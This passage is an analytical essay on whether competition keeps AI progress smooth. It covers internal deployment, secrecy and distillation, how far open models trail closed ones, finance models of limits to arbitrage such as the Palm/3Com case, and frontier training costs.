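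Whether firms race or wait also depends on the cost of research. Hoppe describes work with a co-author on firms that choose when to launch a product whose quality improves over time. If the improvement costs little and mainly takes time, the firms race to launch. If it requires heavy spending on research, the firm that launches second does better, so both have reason to hold back. In a study of 50 markets that Hoppe cites, almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants were more successful on average, which gives some support to waiting.

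Competition can even make a firm wait longer than a monopolist would. In another of Hoppe's models, two firms search for information about a new technology and can also learn from each other's experience. A firm with a competitor gives up less profit by waiting than a monopolist does, because it would have had to share the market.

Firms need not all make the same choice. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini find that one firm may enter early with a low-quality product while the other keeps developing the technology, later sells a better product and makes more money. In AI, such an early entrant would use part of the slack and leave a smaller step for its rival.

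Competing firms may also invest in bursts. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) model a race in which research results arrive after a delay. A firm that has just spent heavily has reason to wait for the results before spending more, but waiting could let its competitors get ahead. The firms alternate between periods of declining investment and periods of no investment. These pauses disappear if results arrive quickly enough.

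In Hoppe's model, a small change in the chance of success can turn waiting into racing, or the reverse. She treats that chance as fixed, but in practice it can change as evidence comes in. If developers have long avoided an expensive project because it will probably fail, a modest piece of good news could start a race to use slack that had built up for years.

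## Slack that nobody has found and slack that one firm keeps private

Developers can race for slack only if more than one of them knows it exists. The premise that slack is visible can fail because nobody has found it yet, or because one firm has found it and kept it private. Undiscovered slack can surprise everyone, including whoever finds it, while private slack surprises only outsiders, and its owner may have been using it for months.

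### Secrets

In the September 2021 chat, Bensinger borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for important information that gives an edge to whoever has it. Such information is either undiscovered or known to only a few people. He suspected that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how common secrets are, and perhaps about how much faster people find and spread a secret when it is worth more.

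He used the Wright brothers to contrast the two men's views. In Yudkowsky's view, the brothers knew something that others didn't, while in Christiano's, plenty of people could see that an aeroplane was possible but had no financial reason to build one. Christiano replied that the brothers probably did know a little that others didn't.

If the invention offered little profit, its neglect is not evidence against the efficient-market argument. A secret in a large, rich industry would be stronger evidence against it. Christiano expects few such secrets in machine learning, and he predicted in the chat that progress there would become less jumpy as the field grew.

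### What an efficient market can't know

Bensinger used a thought experiment to show why undiscovered facts can surprise even a perfectly efficient market. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day allow a bomb able to destroy a city. Bensinger thought that person would have had no reason to find it absurd that a lone scientist might build the first one. The real bomb took rare materials, many scientists and a huge engineering project because of how nuclear physics happens to work. If the physics had been easier, somebody might have built a bomb in secret, the way Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years.

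Bensinger didn't expect AGI to be as extreme a case as a bomb built in a basement. But he argued that the rough efficiency of machine learning can't justify great confidence that no short cut exists, because it shows only that people are probably using the routes they know about. A detailed account of how intelligence works, and of how current models compare with it, could justify that confidence.

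Shah accepted this "as a first pass", but he still expected sudden, high-impact discoveries to be as rare in AI as in other fields until there was evidence against it. He illustrated this with the claim that a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about Alice should give the claim less than a 10 per cent chance, because few homes contain one. Learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween should raise that chance a great deal. Shah was likewise ready to revise his starting figure of about 5 per cent for AI, but had found no comparable evidence.

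A possible reason to treat AI as an exception also came up in the exchange. Nuclear weapons rested on entirely new physics, and Shah thought anyone who learned this should have become much less confident in predictions based on ordinary explosives. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that general intelligence is different in kind from what neural networks do. Shah understood Yudkowsky to believe this but was unconvinced himself.

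Bensinger answered that he expected an exception because humans are a known case. Something allowed people to do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither existed in the environment in which they evolved. He argued that anyone who already knows that a technology resembles "inventing a new human" can learn almost nothing from the average record of all technologies. Shah asked why human-level intelligence should be a special point, any more than the first bridge longer than ten metres was.

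Richard Ngo, another participant, suggested that history is evidence about people, even if not about intelligence. He reasoned that if great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one. Bensinger replied that the rarity of insight doesn't indicate how powerful AGI will be by either route, just as it would not have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the force of a nuclear explosion.

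Shah's evidence is about how often discoveries have a sudden large effect, and Bensinger's examples are about how large that effect could be. Neither depends much on competition. Competition makes it more likely that somebody has already found an easy improvement, but it can't limit the size of an improvement that nobody has thought of. For undiscovered slack, the case for smooth progress therefore depends on the track record of other technologies and on how closely AI resembles them.

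### Why a firm keeps slack private

Competition has more influence over private slack than over undiscovered slack, but it also gives firms a reason to keep their slack private. A firm that publishes a better training method helps its rivals and captures less of the method's value. A firm can usually profit from a method while keeping it secret, because customers buy the model's answers without seeing how the firm trained it. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed little about how it built its first reasoning models.

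Withholding the model itself costs more, since the firm gives up sales. A firm might still do so to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, quotes a participant who expected firms to train a large model and never release it, because it would be uneconomical to sell and rivals might distil it. The firms would instead sell cheaper models distilled from it. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. Others expected this to vary, for example because Meta had a more open culture than OpenAI.

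Safety is another reason. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4.

Even the existence of a model can be worth hiding. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of internal models could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal use might also lead competitors to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues still favour disclosure, with the sensitive details going only to regulators and trusted outsiders. If investors know no more than rivals do, a share price can't reflect the hidden progress.

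A company can still benefit from a model it withholds by using it to write code, generate training data, test other models and run experiments. This is often called internal deployment. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, predict that AI companies will use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else has them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary later updated, writes that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. His examples of temporary exclusive use are GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before release, and three models from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

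### Smooth inside, sudden outside

The same progress can look gradual inside a firm and sudden outside it, as with Opus 4.6. During the later stages of training, Anthropic gave its staff several successive versions, and more employees used the model over time, whereas the public got a single finished model on one day.

Whether such a release counts as a discontinuity depends on how much the model improved during the delay. Suppose the best public model has been gaining one point a month on some index, and a firm improves its private model at the same pace for six months before releasing it. The public sees a sudden rise of six points. On AI Impacts' measure the discontinuity is zero, because the old rate would also have produced six points in six months.

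A discontinuity appears if the firm speeds up in private. Suppose the public trend is one point a month and the firm's model gains two. A release after six months then brings 12 points, which puts it six months ahead of the trend. In general, if private progress runs at k times the public trend for h months, the release produces a discontinuity of (k − 1) × h months. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of ten years as substantial. To produce one after a year of secrecy, the firm would have to progress at 11 times the public trend.

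The obvious way for a firm to speed up is to use its private model for research. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its staff became four times as productive, on average, when they used the model Claude Mythos Preview. If AI progress had accelerated by the same factor and Anthropic had hidden the results for a year, releasing them would have caused a discontinuity of three years. But progress may speed up less than staff do. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, notes that AI laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, so researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips.

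*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public products, since a company's private use of its best systems influences what it can release later and when. An outsider who follows only released models could therefore see a steady trend until the results of much faster private work came out.

The scenario *AI 2027* is an extreme case of this idea. In the version that *Beware delaying public deployment* recounts, a company's AI fully automates research in late 2027 and builds a superintelligent successor by December. The post argues that holding back public deployment could be very harmful because it would open a large gap between public and internal models. In the formula, k is very high here, and h need only be a few months.

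### Two models held back

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release, though Anthropic's staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development. Anthropic also published detailed test results showing a significant leap in the model's ability to attack computer systems. Rivals could therefore see what the model could do but not how to build one like it, and most of them couldn't collect its answers to train their own models.

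AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. AISI saw both jumps in the same month, which counts against a long private lead, even though the jumps look like newly revealed private slack to anyone following public models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so Anthropic had at least one competitor making rapid progress in the same field.

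More direct evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, access to their most capable internal models and private information about the pace of their progress. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of the report, METR found that none of these models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. Publicly documented models are not always publicly available. Mythos Preview, for example, was documented but not available to the public. The comparison date was also about two months after the assessment period, so the finding is consistent with a private lead of a few months.

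In 2025, OpenAI also held back a model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. It released GPT-5 that August, but Delaney and Acharya (2025) pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the other model would stay unreleased for months. They considered such delays increasingly normal.

*Model access for third parties* distinguishes delaying a model's deployment from never releasing it, and considers the second the more severe problem for outsiders. A model that is never released can still affect outsiders, because its owner could use it to design products or train its successors, and outsiders would notice only when those appeared.

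### How private knowledge spreads

A firm can't count on keeping its methods private. According to Epoch AI, methods leak when researchers gossip or change employers, and when rivals reconstruct them from public information. A rival may also gain simply from learning that something is possible, because one laboratory's success gives others a better reason to put people and chips into the same problem.

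Others can copy an AI advance quickly. A small group of academics with limited information about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and some used several times less computation for training.

Even a rival that learns the method immediately needs time to use it. Epoch AI gives three months as an illustrative length for a new training run, during which the leader continues to improve. The rival also has to find out which details matter. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need to do research.

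Distillation is quicker because the rival doesn't need to know the method. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6 per cent after being trained on R1's output. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent, which suggests that very small models can't learn everything the larger model can do.

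Distillation requires a modest amount of text. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude's output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability several-fold, though probably less than tenfold.

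Distillation works only if the rival can use the better model, so a company can block it by keeping the model internal or choosing its customers. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation alone can produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task, because such reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own large-scale trial and error.

### How far open models trail

One rough measure of how fast results spread is the gap between closed models, which their owners keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The gap since January was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 on that index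 and GPT-5.5 scored about 158.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test scores. An open model counted as level with a past leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This is a generous test, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher.

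For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. On the main scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the models could count as level under the generous test.

The four-month figure is the most recent overall estimate in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of work on the subject. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it was four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but on longer exercises it only matched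 a closed model from November 2025.

Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that scores may also be biased against open models, because testers often protect their questions by running these models through outside providers, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

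Open developers may be further behind in knowledge than the measured lag suggests, because the lag is counted from a closed model's release, which may come long after its makers learned how to build it. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and an open model matched it four months after release, the open developer would be ten months behind the first internal use. The comparison also leaves out models that are never released, which Epoch AI names as one reason its estimate may be too low.

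The open developer may also have matched the score without learning the method. A distilled model can reproduce many of its teacher's answers even if its developer can't train the next teacher model. Models with the same score may not be equally useful either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. By contrast, it says the open models of summer 2026, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

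The opposite error is also possible. If a developer hears about a method on the day of a rival's release but needs four months to find chips and train a model, its results will be four months behind even though its knowledge is hardly behind at all. The method is no longer private, and the delay comes from the cost and time of using it.

The lag could grow even if methods leak as fast as they do now. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to run more copies of the best models on their own research. In April 2026 it thought the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years.

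## What finance teaches about known opportunities that stay open

Known opportunities for profit can stay open even in finance, where traders can act within seconds and whole firms look for wrong prices. Arbitrage means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same asset, or a close substitute, where it is expensive. In a survey of research on the limits of arbitrage, Gromb and Vayanos list risk, the expense of betting on a price fall, limits on borrowing and a shortage of capital as obstacles. Known opportunities might persist more easily in AI, where acting on one takes months, but some of the reasons they persist in finance depend on features that AI development lacks.

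### Paying for information

If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody could earn back the cost of the research. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz model this problem. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one, and can pay a fixed cost to learn part of what determines the risky asset's return. Those who pay buy when the news is good, which pushes the price up. The other traders can infer some of the news from the rise, but not all of it, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price.

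Traders switch between paying for information and not paying until both groups do equally well. If the price revealed everything, each informed trader would do better to stop paying and read the price instead. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and one of them could gain by starting again. A market with costly information and fully informative prices therefore has no stable outcome. A market can be stable at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices stay wrong by just enough to cover the cost of the research.

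In the model, the share of the informed traders' information that the price fails to convey is

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the price and the information, c is the cost of the information and a is the traders' aversion to risk. The quantity n compares the uncertainty that the research removes with the uncertainty that remains. If n is 1, the research removes half of the uncertainty. If a × c is then 0.05, the price misses about 10.5 per cent of the information, and doubling the cost raises this to about 22 per cent. The formula applies when some traders pay and others don't. Random noise doesn't appear in it, because a noisier price leads more traders to pay for their own research, until the price is exactly as informative as before.

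AI developers face a similar problem, because rivals can learn from the result of a costly test much as uninformed traders learn from a price. If rivals could copy a success immediately and at no cost, nobody would pay for the test. Some slack therefore has to remain unused for the search to be worthwhile. In the earlier model of AI slack, this remainder was s*, the smallest improvement that repays a project's cost. Competition can't push it to zero, for the reason Grossman and Stiglitz gave.

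The same argument limits how much slack can remain. Grossman and Stiglitz find that when information is very cheap, prices reveal most of what informed traders know, just as s* is very small for a cheap project. Costly information explains why a gap stays open, but not why it would keep growing. If the value of unused improvements never exceeds the cost of finding and testing them, progress can still be smooth.

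### Other people's money

A gap can grow when the people able to close it run short of money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with two contracts for the same German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, he makes 2,500 marks on each contract. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, he has to deposit another 5,000 marks with the exchange there. The gap has doubled, so the trade is more attractive to anyone who can afford it, but an arbitrageur who can't find the money has to close his position at a loss.

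Most arbitrageurs invest clients' money. When an investment loses money, the clients see the loss but can't easily judge the strategy, partly because arbitrageurs keep their methods secret from imitators. Since the clients don't know whether the arbitrageur was unlucky or incompetent, they may reasonably withdraw some of their money, even though this may be just when the opportunity is best.

Shleifer and Vishny give a three-period numerical example of an asset that is certain to be worth $100 in period 3 (prices here are theirs multiplied by 100). Without arbitrageurs, pessimistic investors would drive its price down to $70 in period 1. The arbitrageurs have $20 for each unit of the asset and invest all of it, which raises the price to $90. In period 2, either the pessimists correct their mistake and the price rises to $100, or they become more pessimistic and the price would be $60 without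 arbitrageurs.

In the gloomy case, the arbitrageurs have lost money on what they already hold, and their clients withdraw some funds, so that a 10 per cent loss reduces the money they manage by 12 per cent. The price and the arbitrageurs' funds depend on each other, and settle at $76.36 and $16.36 respectively. A buyer at $90 would have gained 11 per cent by period 3, while a buyer at $76.36 gains 31 per cent. Yet the arbitrageurs have 18 per cent less money than before and are selling some of the asset.

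The outcome depends on how strongly clients react. The model's equations give these figures for the gloomy case:

| Clients' response to losses | Arbitrageurs' funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They replace all the money lost | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| They neither add nor withdraw money | $17.14 | $77.14 |
| A 10 per cent loss shrinks funds by 12 per cent | $16.36 | $76.36 |
| A 10 per cent loss shrinks funds by 20 per cent | $12.00 | $72.00 |
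| A 10 per cent loss shrinks funds by 30 per cent | $0 | $60.00 |

In Shleifer and Vishny's own case, the withdrawals lower the price by only 78 cents, and most of the damage comes from the loss itself. If clients are more nervous, the arbitrageurs leave the market completely. All these figures assume that arbitrageurs invest everything in period 1. They do this only if a further fall seems unlikely enough, which in the original example means a probability below 35 per cent. At 50 per cent, they keep some money back and the period 1 price is only $87.43, so the possibility of a deeper fall weakens the correction before any such fall happens.

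AI developers also spend other people's money on research that their backers find hard to judge. Keeping a method secret protects it from rivals but makes it harder for investors to see its promise, and after a disappointing training run they may refuse to fund the next. A similar problem can arise within a company. Shleifer and Vishny describe a manager who is unsure of a subordinate's ability and closes a losing trade too early. A research director could cancel a good project for the same reason.

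The effect is probably weaker in AI than in finance. Shleifer and Vishny point out that investors can't take their money out of an ordinary company as easily as out of a fund, because the company's assets are harder to sell. A backer who loses faith in an AI company can refuse to invest more, but the company keeps the chips it has already bought. Also, an arbitrageur who loses money because a price has moved further from an asset's true value now has a better opportunity, while a developer who loses money on a failed experiment has usually learned that the method is less promising and may be right to give up.

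The comparison with finance fits AI more closely when developers lose funding for reasons unrelated to their methods. For example, a general fall in share prices might stop AI developers from raising funds for two years while academics kept publishing ideas and chips kept getting cheaper. Promising methods would pile up, and developers could try many of them at once when funding returned.

### Waiting for other traders

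Arbitrageurs with plenty of money may still wait for one another. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, analyse a mispricing that is corrected only when enough arbitrageurs trade against it, because none can move the price alone. They learn about the error one after another, without knowing how early they are. Each pays for as long as a bet stays open, so betting long before the others is costly.

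Suppose one hundred traders discover, one each day, that a share is overpriced, and the price will fall when sixty of them have bet against it. A bet costs $1 a day to maintain and pays $30 when the price falls. If everyone bets immediately, the first trader pays for 59 days and loses $29, while the fiftieth pays for ten days and gains $20. A trader who doesn't know her place in the order has reason to wait, but if she waits too long, she misses the fall.

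Abreu and Brunnermeier show that rational traders in this position usually delay before acting. The delay is longer if bets cost more to hold, if traders learn of the error at more widely spread times, or if more traders are needed to correct the price. The delay can continue even after every trader knows the price is wrong, because none can be sure that everyone knows that everyone else knows. As an example of a lasting error, Abreu and Brunnermeier cite three bonds issued by RJR Nabisco that differed only in how they paid interest. The one that paid in cash traded far above the others for two years.

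Their model also predicts that traders correct larger pricing errors sooner and trade against a large enough one immediately. If this carries over to AI, the largest pockets of slack should disappear soonest, as the efficient-market argument requires. But traders in the model have little reason to investigate information that others are ignoring, however important it is, because a bet on it makes money only when others trade on it too.

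An AI developer who waits for someone else to prove a method usually has a different motive from the traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. Those traders already know that the price is wrong, and they wait because they could lose money by acting too early. The developer is more like the firms in Hoppe's models of technology adoption, which wait to learn from a rival's experience whether a technology is profitable. A developer who is already confident in a neglected training method can use it and profit from the better model, whether or not anyone else adopts the method.

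Some AI slack can be exploited only if several parties act. A new kind of chip may be useful only once engineers have written software for it, cloud companies have installed it and enough developers have agreed to rent it. Each might believe that the chip is better and still wait for the others to commit. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), news that lets traders coordinate can move prices by more than its content would justify. Similarly, one successful demonstration of the chip could bring in many companies that already suspected it would work. Its use would then rise suddenly, even though nobody had discovered much.

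### Palm and 3Com

It is usually hard to prove that a price is wrong, because people can disagree about what an asset is worth. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) studied cases in which simple arithmetic was enough to prove it. The best known involves Palm, which made hand-held computers, and its parent company, 3Com, which sold networking equipment.

On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95 per cent to 3Com shareholders before the end of the year, at a rate of about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145 for its Palm shares alone. 3Com also had other profitable businesses and more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Yet its shares fell from $104.13 to $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus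 $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total.

Newspapers explained the opportunity the next day, but the implied value of 3Com's other businesses stayed below zero for 47 trading days. To profit, a trader had to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them and buying them back later. Few Palm shares were available to borrow. Lamont and Thaler cite a report that the brokers and institutions controlling much of the stock had generally agreed not to lend it until some time after the sale.

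Prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, show how severe the shortage was. On 17 March, traders could use options to imitate a short sale of Palm lasting until November at an effective selling price of $39.12, while the shares traded at $55.25. Lamont and Thaler calculate that this difference was equivalent to paying 147 per cent a year to borrow the shares.

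Traders exploited the opportunity gradually, at the pace that the supply of shares to borrow allowed. By 17 March the implied value of the rest of 3Com had risen from minus $63 to about minus $16 a share. Short sales grew from 19 per cent of the publicly traded Palm shares at the first count to 45 per cent a month later. By July they had reached 148 per cent, which was possible because people who bought borrowed shares could lend them again. The rest of the gap closed, and the implied value became positive, when 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved its plan and set a date for distributing the Palm shares.

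Palm wasn't the only case. Lamont and Thaler found 18 comparable share sales between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them the parent company was clearly priced below the value of its stake in the subsidiary. The error lasted only two days in one of the six and, by their count, at least two months in the other five. All six were technology companies, and five of the sales took place in late 1999 or in 2000, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such errors are in calmer times.

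Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, dispute that the prices were irrational. They argue that Lamont and Thaler treated two different assets as the same. An investor who owned publicly traded Palm shares could lend them for a fee, but 3Com couldn't lend the shares it held. If the fees will bring in $28 before the distribution, a Palm share that trades at $100 is worth only $72 when 3Com holds it. The fees were high, at about 25 per cent a year from 10 April to 9 May and about 50 per cent afterwards. Investors also couldn't be sure that the distribution would go ahead. Cherkes and colleagues cite a study of 84 companies priced below the value of their stakes in subsidiaries, in which 30 per cent of the gaps never closed.

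Even if 3Com's other businesses and cash were worth nothing, this explanation requires lending fees and doubts to have made up about $41 of Palm's $95 price on the first day. It must also explain why some investors held Palm shares without lending them out, since every share must have a final owner who doesn't lend it. Cherkes and colleagues suggest that these owners doubted that the distribution would happen. But Lamont and Thaler show that on 17 March an investor could have used options to imitate owning Palm until November for 23 per cent less than the shares cost, so doubts about 3Com's plans can't explain why anyone paid the higher price.

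### Efficient or merely inexploitable

Both sides accept that most traders could not easily profit from the gap, whether or not Palm's price was rational. People often use "market efficiency" to mean both that prices are right and that the market is hard to beat, but Lamont and Thaler separate the two ideas. If nobody can sell a share short, its price can be far too high and traders still can't profit from the error, so the market is inexploitable but not efficient.

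The same distinction applies to AI slack. A university researcher might know of a much better training method but lack the money to test it on a large model. She could write to the leading laboratories, but they receive hundreds of similar claims and can't tell which are true without expensive tests. She can't profit from her knowledge, and testing every claim may not be profitable for any laboratory. The slack exists and at least one person knows about it, but nobody can easily make money from it.

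The fact that nobody is making easy money from slack therefore shows that there is little of it only if somebody has the knowledge, money and authority to use it. If a barrier keeps everyone out and then falls suddenly, as it would if the price of a large test dropped a hundredfold, many people can take the opportunity at once.

### A product instead of a price correction

AI slack is in one respect easier to exploit than a wrong price. Someone who bet against Palm could profit only if the gap closed, and might run out of money first. A developer with a better model can sell its answers to customers straight away, even if every rival and investor thinks the method behind it is worthless.

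Exploiting AI slack also doesn't require short selling. When short selling is difficult, sceptics can't push a price down, so the most optimistic buyers set it. Lamont and Thaler use this to explain how Palm could become so expensive. With AI slack, optimists improve efficiency instead. The developer most confident in an untried method will be the first to test it, and sceptical rivals can't stop the test. The slack remains only if every developer able to use it is too pessimistic, too poor or too distracted. This makes long neglect less likely, but it also means that overconfident developers will waste money on methods that don't work.

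Copying also has different effects in finance and AI. Arbitrageurs who copy a trade close the price gap and leave less profit for one another. When ten laboratories adopt the same training method, each may earn less from it, but all ten models improve.

Arbitrageurs could also work out the size of the mispricing of Palm relative to 3Com with simple arithmetic, but AI developers can't look up how many months of progress an untested method is worth. They may all know that a method exists and still greatly underestimate its value.

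Given these differences, costly tests and lost funding are the two mechanisms from finance most likely to keep AI slack unused. Waiting for others to agree should matter less, except for technologies that several companies have to adopt together.

### What interest rates could reveal

A separate question is whether financial markets reflect expectations of AI progress at all. One place to look is the real interest rate, the rate that lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both effects push the rate up. A standard formula in economics is

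r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. (This ρ has nothing to do with the correlation in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.) If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent a year gives a rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 19 per cent, the pace at which world output doubles in four years, gives 20 per cent.

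Expecting a catastrophe should also raise long-term interest rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. By this reasoning, ordinary long-term rates would be a sign that most investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction before the loans come due.

However, even a perfectly informed bond market would reveal little about jumps. Suppose consumption will be eight times as high in 30 years. It could grow by about 7 per cent every year, or stay flat for decades and then rise almost all at once. Average growth is the same on both paths, so the formula gives the same 30-year rate. To tell the paths apart, we would have to compare rates on loans of different lengths.

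The limits of arbitrage also make long-term rates a poor guide to what the best-informed people believe. Someone who thinks rates are too low can sell long-term bonds short. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about 44 per cent of its value if its yield rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, so the profit could be large. But the trader makes that profit only when other investors change their minds or the growth arrives. Until then, the trader has to pay to keep the bet open. Clients may also leave after a few bad years, as Shleifer and Vishny argue, so a fund manager whose view of AI would be proved right in ten years could go out of business after three.

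### What share prices measure

Share prices respond more directly to AI news, but they measure expected profits. Suppose a new model will create $100 billion of value and its developer will capture 5 per cent of it. The developer's market value should eventually rise by $5 billion. If investors had given the model an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, $4 billion of that was already in the price, and the release should add only $1 billion. A small reaction to a major release may therefore mean that investors expected it, or that they think customers and imitators will get most of the benefit.

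An advance that helps AI users can hurt a particular company. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, saw its shares fall sharply in January 2025 after the release of DeepSeek's R1. One interpretation is that investors took R1 as evidence of algorithmic slack. If developers can get similar results from fewer chips, they might buy fewer. But cheaper AI could attract so many new users that demand for chips rises. The fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore some evidence of what investors expected the company to earn, but very weak evidence of how far AI had advanced.

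It is also hard to establish whether such a fall was justified. Lamont and Thaler cite the economist Eugene Fama's point that any test of whether a price is right also tests the tester's theory of what the price should be. Palm was an exception because its price could be compared with 3Com's. Nvidia's shares have no such comparison, so when someone thinks the market underestimates AI, either the market price or their own view of AI could be wrong.

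Even so, share prices affect how soon developers use slack by influencing who can raise money. Lamont and Thaler note that companies attract too much capital when their shares are overpriced and too little when underpriced. During a boom, an AI company could fund tests of methods that don't yet justify their cost, and so use slack early. After a crash, the same company might be unable to pay for tests that had become worthwhile.

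## Few firms, large fixed costs and uncertain returns

Even when investors are generous, only a few companies can pay to train AI models at the largest scale. The premise that several actors can use slack could fail because too few have the money, or because those that do doubt they will get it back.

### What a frontier model costs

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the company trained it on 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days. It gives a press estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for the cost, assuming a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per processor-hour. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the next model to need 400,000 processors. If the price and the length of the run stayed the same, training that model would cost about $2 billion to $4 billion.

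Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the cost of the most expensive training run to date has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, after inflation. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that, if the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. It also found that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, so the cost of computation alone understates the total.

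The final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. Only about 10 per cent of that went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other work. At that ratio, a company whose final runs cost $1 billion a year would need $10 billion a year for all its research and development computation.

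Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because the chips sit idle between runs or while engineers deal with failed jobs. Some hardware slack is therefore a by-product of the search for better methods.

Following the leaders costs much less. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) reported spending $141 million and $216 million on research computation over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's 2024 spending was 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's. If followers could skip most experiments by copying, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of the leaders'. Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax but only 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, close to OpenAI's 9.6 per cent. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

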